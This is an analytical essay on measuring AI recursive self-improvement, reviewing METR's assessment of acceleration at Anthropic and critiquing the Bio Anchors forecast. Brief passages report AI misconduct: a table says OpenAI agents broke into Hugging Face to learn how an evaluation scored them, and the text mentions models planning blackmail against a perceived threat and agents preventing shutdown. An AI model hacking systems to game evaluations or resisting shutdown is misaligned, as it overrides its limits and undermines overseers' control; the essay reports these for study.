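AI progress can speed up without AI contributing to the research. If companies hire more researchers, buy more chips and spend more on data, their models improve faster, and test scores curve upwards much as they would if AI had begun to improve itself. Economists call this an identification problem, because several causes could produce the same outcome and we can't tell from the outcome alone which one did.

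All of these inputs have grown quickly. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

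Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as useful every year, so effective compute grows twelvefold a year. To make two years of progress in one, a company would have to raise its effective compute 144-fold. If its algorithms improved at the usual pace, it would need 48 times as much training compute, which an auditor with access to its records would almost certainly notice. If its compute grew at the usual pace, its algorithms would have to improve 36-fold, which is more than three times the usual pace on a logarithmic scale. Even then, the cause might be more hiring or more chips for experiments. An assessor testing a takeoff model therefore has to measure each term of its equation separately.

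### Returns to research

The returns to research, r, determine whether fully automated research would accelerate if nothing else ran short. When software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady exponential rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1.

To measure how fast research effort grows, Cunningham and colleagues average the growth of human researchers, computing power for experiments and AI systems that do research, weighting each by what companies spend on it. Staff and chips have each grown roughly threefold a year, so the paper uses threefold for the total. The estimates of algorithmic progress it collects vary much more. The last column below is calculated from those estimates, assuming that research effort triples every year.

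| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho (2026) | All stages of development | 10 times | 2.1 |

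Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Takeoff models describe leading systems, so the figure for small models is the least relevant. Without that figure, r still ranges from 0.8 to 2.1, and the threshold for acceleration lies inside that range. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are also uncertain, which makes the recent figures less reliable.

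Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly. They take the rise in capability, subtract what the growth in training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to algorithms. This works if better algorithms help equally at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the gains appear mainly in large training runs. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues write down, capability is

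C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until the company buys more compute. An r measured while compute was growing could therefore be far too high for a software explosion, in which AI does research on a fixed stock of chips. It's also possible that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and that they would find other kinds if compute stopped growing. The historical data can't decide between these two explanations.

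Research effort is harder to measure now that AI contributes some of the labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If this input kept growing at that rate and made up 5 percent of research spending, while everything else tripled each year, research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year. Threefold annual algorithmic progress would then imply an r of 0.7, but an assessor who counted only people and chips would estimate 1.

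### What AI adds to research

A controlled trial, which compares work done with AI against similar work done without it, is better evidence of AI's effect than a worker's impression. METR ran one in 2025 with experienced open-source developers and found that the AI tools of the time made them less productive.

Most of the later figures are workers' own estimates. In METR's survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, the estimates ranged from 1.4 to 2 times normal productivity. In April, Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview reported an estimate of about 4 times for its own staff. By October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable unreleased model estimated around 12 times. This was double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

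Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because employees answered them with little effort and one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. The company's gain can be much smaller. If half of the work goes 12 times as fast and the other half goes no faster, the whole goes only 1.85 times as fast. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, where human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

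Usage figures show that researchers value AI, but they don't measure its effect either. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. OpenAI presumably thinks the money is well spent, but it has a reason to present its agents as useful, and the chart doesn't measure what the spending produced.

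In September 2026 Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude does. The index's scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI collaborates under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26 percent of the work was at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

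The software-explosion models describe what happens if AI does nearly all AI research, and the index helps to establish how close AI is to that point. By this measure, AI was still well short in August but had come a long way in six months. Anthropic reported the numbers itself, compiling them from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate work done by AI.

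The share of research work led by AI can also rise without research speeding up. If Claude makes routine experiments so easy to run that researchers order ten times as many, the share of AI-led work goes up even if the important discoveries arrive no sooner. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that more AI participation doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement, which requires the gains from one round to make further gains easier.

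### How fast models are improving

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but METR made the measurements. The horizon doubled about three times from each figure to the next, so this rough series shows steady exponential growth. By May 2026 it had reached about 12 hours, one further doubling.

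The series became hard to interpret soon afterwards. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This limit came at a bad time, because AI seems to have started contributing substantially to research in 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch believes a faster trend began in early 2024. This acceleration probably happened without feedback, because it began about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, and METR's trial suggests that AI tools were still slowing some experienced programmers down in 2025.

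The index's actual rise can also be compared with the rise expected from growth in inputs. Using Epoch's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points, so twelvefold yearly growth would add about 16 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Ordinary growth in compute and algorithms is therefore enough to explain the public trend.

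By contrast, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, used data from inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed some fifteen employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

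The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Scores since October 2025 grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as statistical noise. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true value near 1.3 or near 3.

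thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites lower figures from two earlier Anthropic system cards, at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because it included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably have concluded that the trend was unchanged apart from one jump with Mythos.

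METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, and thought that other factors had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI supplies 80 percent of the extra speed, progress would have been 1.2 times as fast without AI. On the earlier assumption that training compute grows fourfold a year, AI would have made algorithmic progress a little more than twice as fast. That is close to the limit in Whitfill and Wu's model when σ is 0.5 and chips are fixed, where unlimited research labour can at most double research effort. But Anthropic's chips were not fixed and the estimate is rough, so we can't use it to tell whether such a limit exists. METR saw no evidence that major bottlenecks would arise in the next twelve months, but it had little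 confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a separate report with the company's own analysis. METR thinks its calculation may exaggerate the real improvement, because the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

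Earlier forecasts give some idea of how surprising the result is. In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20 percent, and the median superforecaster said 8 percent. A growth rate 1.9 times the earlier one at a single company falls short of tripling, but it should raise those probabilities because it is well on the way there with about three years left.

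### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without the acceleration becoming self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that keeps rising while human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stay constant. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout METR's assessment, so a twofold speed-up doesn't meet this definition, even if AI caused most of it.

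Their basic model has a loop with two links. Better algorithms, together with training compute, make AI more capable. More capable AI, together with human researchers, then finds better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

r × e × c > 1,

where c is the percentage rise in capability when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 percent, and e is the percentage rise in research effort when capability rises by 1 percent. The simpler software model in effect assumes that e × c equals 1, so that doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the research. Here it is something to measure.

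Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithms and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They define capability as the exponential of the ECI, which makes c about 6.5. The condition then requires e to be above 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition at that step if the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

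Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual value starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI had made researchers four times as productive by the time of Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's staff reported, productivity would have risen about 9 percent per point. A doubling of software efficiency would then raise research effort by a little under half, and the next doubling would take about 1.4 times as long. They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

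This conclusion depends heavily on r. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough for a self-sustaining loop. Without better estimates of r, the calculation can't exclude such a loop, but it produces one only with both a high estimate of algorithmic progress and rather generous reports from employees.

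The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year, but the condition depends on the gain from the next point. Anthropic employees' estimates of their productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the company's best internal model in October. If research effort really had doubled, the gain per point would exceed the 15 percent threshold as long as the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better. The estimates come from the same casual polls that METR distrusted, so they aren't good evidence that the company has crossed the threshold. But an assessor should repeat the calculation for each new model, since Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. In a July note for METR (2026), two of them called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

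Other versions of the model show how an acceleration could begin and then stop. Suppose that training relies on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and further improvement can never make it more than twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) similarly compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the low-hanging fruit. A researcher who saw only the early gains might mistake them for the start of an explosion.

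Progress could also accelerate only on tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while AI's usefulness in the wider economy grows at its old rate. METR's result is compatible with this because its index covers that kind of task. On the other hand, capabilities could keep accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to sustain this, because better AI earns money that pays for more chips and data. The calibration omits this economic loop because it is slower.

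### Naam and Amodei

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He added that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

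The two claims are compatible, because people use "recursive self-improvement" both for any feedback from AI to its own development and for feedback strong enough to run away. METR's report supports Amodei in the first sense, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to run away. Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve itself in the first sense.

Naam's figure is higher than the one from the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Different assumptions about the productivity gain could explain a gap this large. If AI had made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive over the same 16 points, as in METR's survey, the loop would need to be 3.6 to 7 times stronger.

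Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's other arguments: OpenAI's data suggest that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process, returns diminish, and AI progress shows no sign of accelerating. The last point was reasonable given the public data in September, but METR's November report counts against it. The report does not affect Naam's argument about diminishing returns, which the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support with an estimate that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last.

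The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the opposite. He argues that AI overtakes the best people within a few years in any field where it can check answers and practise thousands of times, and that AI research is such a field. He also estimates that an automated researcher working day and night at ten times human speed would do about 50 times as much work each week. This estimate covers only labour, so a shortage of chips for experiments could still slow the research.

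### A refutation based on 2023 to 2025

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, completed at the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) concluded that none of the phenomena required by the classic argument for existential risk had appeared, namely sustained recursive self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and intractable lethal misalignment (dangerous goals that developers can't correct). The article also claims that capabilities still depended entirely on resources that people control. The absence of each phenomenon counts against the argument only if the condition for expecting it had been met.

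| Phenomenon | Condition for expecting it | Did the condition hold by late 2025? | Evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained self-improvement | AI does nearly all of its own research | No | Anthropic's index showed no fully autonomous research in August |
| Progress that depends partly on AI's own work | AI helps substantially with research | Doubtful | METR attributes most of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic to AI |
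| Strategic awareness | A system can understand its situation and plan | Partly | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an evaluation scored them |
| Intractable lethal misalignment | A system is far more capable than people | No | No known system meets the condition |

El Louadi was right that nobody had observed an intelligence explosion and that people, not models, had designed the major new architectures of the period. Nobody has observed an explosion since. According to McCandlish's summary of METR's findings, AI still can't make the most important contributions to training on its own. But since AI wasn't yet doing the research, the absence of an explosion is weak evidence about what would happen if it did.

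His claim about strategic awareness was already open to dispute. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment of June 2025, the models had seemed to recognise a threat and plan against it. They may have been playing a role, which affects how to interpret the behaviour, but an assessor still can't record the behaviour as absent.

El Louadi offers two charts as stronger evidence. The first shows smooth improvement from 2012 to 2025 with no upward bend. He explains that the line plots predicted performance rather than test results. He calculated it from the growth of training compute using a scaling law, which is a formula relating compute to a model's errors. A line made this way would have stayed smooth however much AI was contributing to research, so it can't be evidence that AI contributed nothing.

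The second chart shows annual spending on research and development rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Because scores cannot exceed 100 percent, gains in points can shrink even when models remove the same share of their errors. For example, with invented starting scores, a rise from 44 to 60.1 percent removes 29 percent of a model's errors, and a rise from 88 to 91.6 percent removes 30 percent. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now stop being useful within months. Rising costs would not refute an explosion in any case, because r already accounts for them, as it does for Thorstad's examples of ideas becoming harder to find.

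El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. But while people do nearly all the research, a model with an r of 2 and a model with an r of 0.5 both give a probability close to 1 that no explosion occurs. The Bayes factor between them is therefore also close to 1, and the absence of an explosion barely favours either. It is evidence against the expectation, which Good held, that AI would take over the research sooner.

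## Finding which assumption failed: the Bio Anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford the computing needed to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did if many copies of it were run. Her report, usually called Bio Anchors, gave a median of about 2050 and was among the most influential AI forecasts of the early 2020s. Many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. The report is a good case for finding which assumption failed because Cotra based her forecast on separate inputs and published her reasons for each.

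### How Cotra reached a date

Cotra compared how much computing training would require with how much a developer could buy. She measured both in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). For scale, training GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP.

She based the requirement on the human brain, since it shows that general intelligence is possible. For the estimates she trusted most, Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the formula

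training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model performs per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra set it at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, about 3 × 10^14 if it resembles today's neural networks. K × P^α is the number of learning episodes the model needs, which rises a little more slowly than P because α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a small change has improved the model.

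Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. H could be one second if predicting the next word is enough, or several years if the model has to practise long projects from start to finish. Increasing H from one second to a million seconds (about 12 days) multiplies the requirement by a million. She therefore split this approach into three hypotheses and added three others. The table combines her weights with rounded medians from her report and a summary by Epoch AI.

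| Hypothesis | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns over seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns over hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
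| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns over months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computing as all nervous systems performed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is larger still | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra then ruled out amounts of computing that companies had already used. She reasoned that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would probably have built a transformative model, or at least a hugely profitable one.

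The forecast used three trends to determine what developers could afford. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow rapidly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between hypotheses.

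Effective compute combines these trends by multiplying the compute used in a run by the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year, here 2020. If algorithms are four times as efficient as in 2020, a run of 10^25 FLOP counts as 4 × 10^25. Cotra instead lowered the compute requirement as algorithms improved, which is equivalent. The forecast gave transformative AI a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

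### The inputs six years later

Scott Alexander compared these inputs with later data in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He relied on work by John Crox, who had checked Davidson's takeoff model, a descendant of Bio Anchors, against Epoch AI's estimates.

| Input | Cotra's assumption | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Halves every 2.5 years | Close to the forecast |
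| Spending on the largest run | Grows fast until 2025, then doubles every two years | Close so far, but the period after 2025 has only begun |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Longer runs added to the growth in computing |
| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3 times a year | About 3 times a year |
| Computing required | Medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP | Unknown |

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of this error on a logarithmic scale. Over six years, the full error compounds to a factor of about 700. Epoch AI estimates that better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year, though other estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 to 10 times.

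Cotra had warned readers that she had "spent the least time" on this input. Her main source was a study in which Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much computing each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The amount halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew 1.7-fold a year. Cotra chose a slower rate because researchers can work directly on improving a benchmark score, but not on a transformative task that no model can yet do.

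Her adjustment made the error worse, but even the unadjusted rate of 1.7 was far below 3. The larger problem came from relying on a study of image classifiers. Alexander explains that progress can look ten times slower on an easy task, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, than on a hard one. Matching a classifier from 2012 is easy by today's standards, whereas building the best model in the world is hard. So the study may have been accurate about image classifiers, but the bridging assumption that the most advanced models would improve at a similar rate was wrong.

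### What a corrected date can prove

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in about 2030 when Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers. This date matches many current forecasts, and Alexander concludes that the basic approach was sound and one bad parameter caused most of the error.

An invented example shows why this conclusion is too quick. Suppose that the required computing exceeds what anyone can afford by 10 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If physical computing adds 0.5 orders a year and algorithms add 0.15, the gap closes in

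10 / (0.5 + 0.15) ≈ 15 years.

If algorithms add 0.48 orders of magnitude a year, a threefold gain, the original gap of 10 orders closes in about 10 years. It also closes in about 10 years if algorithms add only 0.15 orders a year and the original gap was 6.6 orders.

| Gap (orders) | Computing adds per year | Algorithms add per year | Years to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 15.4 |
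| 10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 13.3 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 10.2 |
| 6.6 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 10.2 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 20.0 |
| 13 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 13.3 |

If we knew only that the gap had closed in 10 years, we couldn't tell whether the original forecaster had been wrong about algorithms or about the requirement. This is a numerical example of the Duhem-Quine problem. Someone who corrects an input after the fact can also stop once the date looks right, even if other inputs are still wrong.

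Crox's recalculation changed two inputs, the growth rates and the effective compute required for full automation. The new growth rates alone moved the forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. He also estimated that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowered the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Both changes together gave late 2028, and his average across several scenarios was 2030. A large part of the improvement therefore came from changing the compute requirement, which nobody can yet measure. He admitted that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to support with data.

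The comparison is also with other forecasts, not with an event. Today's forecasters have seen the same recent data as Crox, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Nobody had trained a transformative model by 2026, and Cotra's median of about 2050 hasn't failed yet. An assessor can only say that the measured trends no longer support it.

Cotra could have learned in 2020 which inputs mattered most by doing a fuller sensitivity analysis, which means changing each input within its plausible range and recording how far the answer moves. She did discuss the most important inputs and let readers change them. But Alexander quotes Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who objected that using single values for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress made her forecast overconfident. In the example, rates from 0.15 to 0.48 give answers from 10 to 15 years, a range that a forecaster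 hides by entering only 0.15.

A test also has to vary the inputs together, because their errors can add up or cancel. In the table, a gap of 13 orders of magnitude with fast algorithmic progress takes almost as long to close as a gap of 10 with slightly faster growth in computing.

### Whether the requirement was wrong too

One reply to Alexander argued that he had blamed the wrong input. The critic thought that the hard part was estimating how much computing a transformative model needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Averaging several guesses helps only if the method behind them has some connection to the facts. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for more than 90 percent of the computing, although it's hard to see what they have to do with the evolution of human intelligence.

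Alexander answers that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor that assumes a brain-sized network learning over hours or days barely changes the date. This shows that the strange anchors had little effect on the median, but it gives no reason to trust the remaining anchor.

He also says that the choice of horizon matters little when there are twelve orders of magnitude to cross, but Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders apart. Crossing that gap takes almost 13 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and about 7 years if it grows 10.7-fold. One forecaster who changed only the compute requirement and kept Cotra's other inputs got a median of about 2030.

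The critic is therefore right that the requirement matters a lot, but nobody has shown that it was wrong. If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, the largest runs now use the equivalent of roughly 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, about ten times the median of the lifetime anchor. No transformative model has appeared, so this anchor has lost some support, though Cotra gave it only 5 percent to begin with. The median of the short-horizon anchor is still about a hundred times larger than today's largest runs. At the same growth rate, developers would reach it around 2028, and that anchor's prediction can't be tested at its median until then.

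Alexander thinks METR's results have already ruled out the short horizon, because AI systems can do tasks that take people much longer than a few seconds and still aren't AGI. But METR measures the length of the tasks a trained system can do, whereas Cotra's H describes how much experience each episode of learning requires. Cotra explicitly allowed for models learning skills over short horizons and then applying them to longer tasks. A model that learns mainly by predicting the next word and can then do an hour's work is evidence for the short-horizon hypothesis.

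### Objections to the method itself

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who projected in 1988 that strong AI would arrive in about 2010. Yudkowsky argued that people almost never correctly predict when a new technology will arrive until it's about two years away. He thought the computing done by brains or evolution was little help in predicting when AI would arrive, because researchers would probably find a different method that made the calculation irrelevant. He also thought Cotra's dates were too late.

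According to Alexander, no such change of method had happened by 2026. AI had improved mostly through more computing power and measurable gains in efficiency, much as Cotra assumed. But he gives Yudkowsky credit for arguing that if current methods weren't going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to invent better ones, so AI should arrive earlier in either case.

If AI arrives earlier than Cotra forecast, Yudkowsky will have been right about the direction of her error. It would be harder to credit him with a forecast, because he offered few numbers of his own, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022) notes. If AI arrives early through ordinary scaling, that would also count against his reason for distrusting her calculation.

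The main dispute about the structure of Cotra's formula concerns a change in 2024, when developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain Cotra's error. His critic calls it exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The critic adds that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations used about a hundred times as much as their predecessors. Another participant replied that longer answers quickly become more expensive than hiring people, so this method can't replace larger training runs for long. Cotra's formula counts only training compute, so its structure would be wrong if the compute used to produce answers became equally important.

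Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the report on other grounds in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. If Cotra's calculation was only meant to give a rough latest date for transformative AI, a long delay after the computing became affordable would refute it, but an early arrival wouldn't. However, the report also gave a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, and an arrival before then would count against that number whatever the median was meant to show.

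### Inputs chosen to suit the answer

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested that "social pressures and vibes" had more or less determined the answer in advance. On this view, if Cotra had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she might have changed another input until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was accusing her of the motivated thinking that most people do most of the time, not of deceit.

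Alexander apparently replied that looking into the matter had made him believe this less. He said Cotra had found only one suitable study of algorithmic progress, so she had little freedom to choose that number, and the other inputs were more or less correct. The commenter answered that Cotra's own 2022 update had moved her median to 2040 through about five changes, none of which was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress, so she could have reached an earlier date in several reasonable ways.

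The commenter seems right about how much freedom Cotra had to adjust the answer. She said that the weights on her hypotheses depended on intuitions that vary from person to person. But this doesn't show that she used that freedom, and a critic could raise the same suspicion about almost any respectable date. Dated drafts would provide better evidence if they showed that inputs changed after Cotra saw the result, and always in ways that moved it towards the same answer. In future forecasts, one group could set the inputs and another could calculate the date, with neither seeing the other's work until both had finished.

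Even proof of motivated reasoning wouldn't show which number was wrong. An assessor would still have to check the inputs.

### Signs of each kind of fault

Bio Anchors contains examples, or possible examples, of five common faults. The same faults can occur in models without equations. For instance, a shutdown test has an unmet antecedent if the agent never notices that it could prevent the shutdown.

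| Fault | Sign | Example from Bio Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad measurement | Two reasonable ways of measuring the same thing differ by more than the error that needs explaining | Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress run from 1.5 to 10 times |
| Unmet antecedent | The condition for the predicted event has not occurred | Nobody has used as much effective compute as most of the anchors require |
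| Wrong parameter | A direct measurement differs from the assumed value, and correcting it also improves predictions that played no part in the correction | Algorithms improved about 3 times a year instead of 1.3 |
| Failed bridging assumption | A relationship holds where researchers measured it but not where the modeller applied it | Progress on old image classifiers was a poor guide to progress on the most advanced models |
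| Wrong structure | The answer is still wrong when every input is right, or a supposed constant needs a new value in every period | Training compute may stop tracking capability if models gain more from computing longer at each answer |

Checking the measurements and the antecedent first helps an assessor avoid repairing a model that isn't broken. One fault can also cause another, as when a failed bridging assumption gave Cotra a wrong parameter. If algorithmic gains depend on the size of the training run, no single rate could have been right, and the model's structure needs changing too.

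A component check compares each input with its own data before the final event occurs. If algorithmic efficiency had grown by a factor of 1.3 a year, algorithms would have been 1.7 times as efficient after two years, compared with 9 times if efficiency had tripled each year. Even a rough measurement in 2022 could have detected this fivefold difference. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms could reduce the short-horizon requirement by at most a factor of 100 by the end of the century. Threefold yearly progress would exceed that limit in a little over four years.

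Checking each component separately can also expose errors that cancel. In the invented example, a gap of 7 orders of magnitude that closes at 0.455 orders a year also takes 15 years to close. A forecaster who had assumed 10 orders and 0.65 a year would get the date right with both inputs wrong, and would have no reason to expect the next forecast to succeed.

To test the structure, an assessor needs observations that played no part in building or correcting the model. For example, someone could use only models released before 2024 to estimate how benchmark scores rise with effective compute, then predict the scores of later models from their training compute. If models that compute for longer before answering scored far above the prediction, training compute alone would no longer be an adequate measure. If they scored close to the prediction, Alexander's view that the change in 2024 was minor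 would gain support. Anyone who adjusts the formula after seeing the later scores will need new data to test it again.

No such data exist for the requirement, because no transformative model exists yet. The nearest substitute is to compare existing models with animals that have smaller brains. Cotra noted that her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be much less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees, and she thought this was not obviously inconsistent with the evidence. Researchers could make similar comparisons for later models and larger animals, but they would first have to decide how to compare a system that writes code with an animal that finds food.

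## When a model that predicts badly is still useful

People often defend a model whose predictions have failed by saying that it still clarifies the problem. Sometimes they are right. Economists still teach models with plainly false conclusions, and physics students still start with a planet pulled only by the Sun. But anyone can say this about any model, so an assessor needs a way to tell when it is true. Turner's theorems on power-seeking are a good first case because he defended them this way and later gave up much of the defence.

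### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

In an online discussion of Turner's early theorems, Richard Ngo told him it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He asked what the optimal policy for a human would be, meaning the best possible arrangement of neurons for reproductive success. A person with that arrangement would probably be born knowing a vast amount, which doesn't help predict what real people do.

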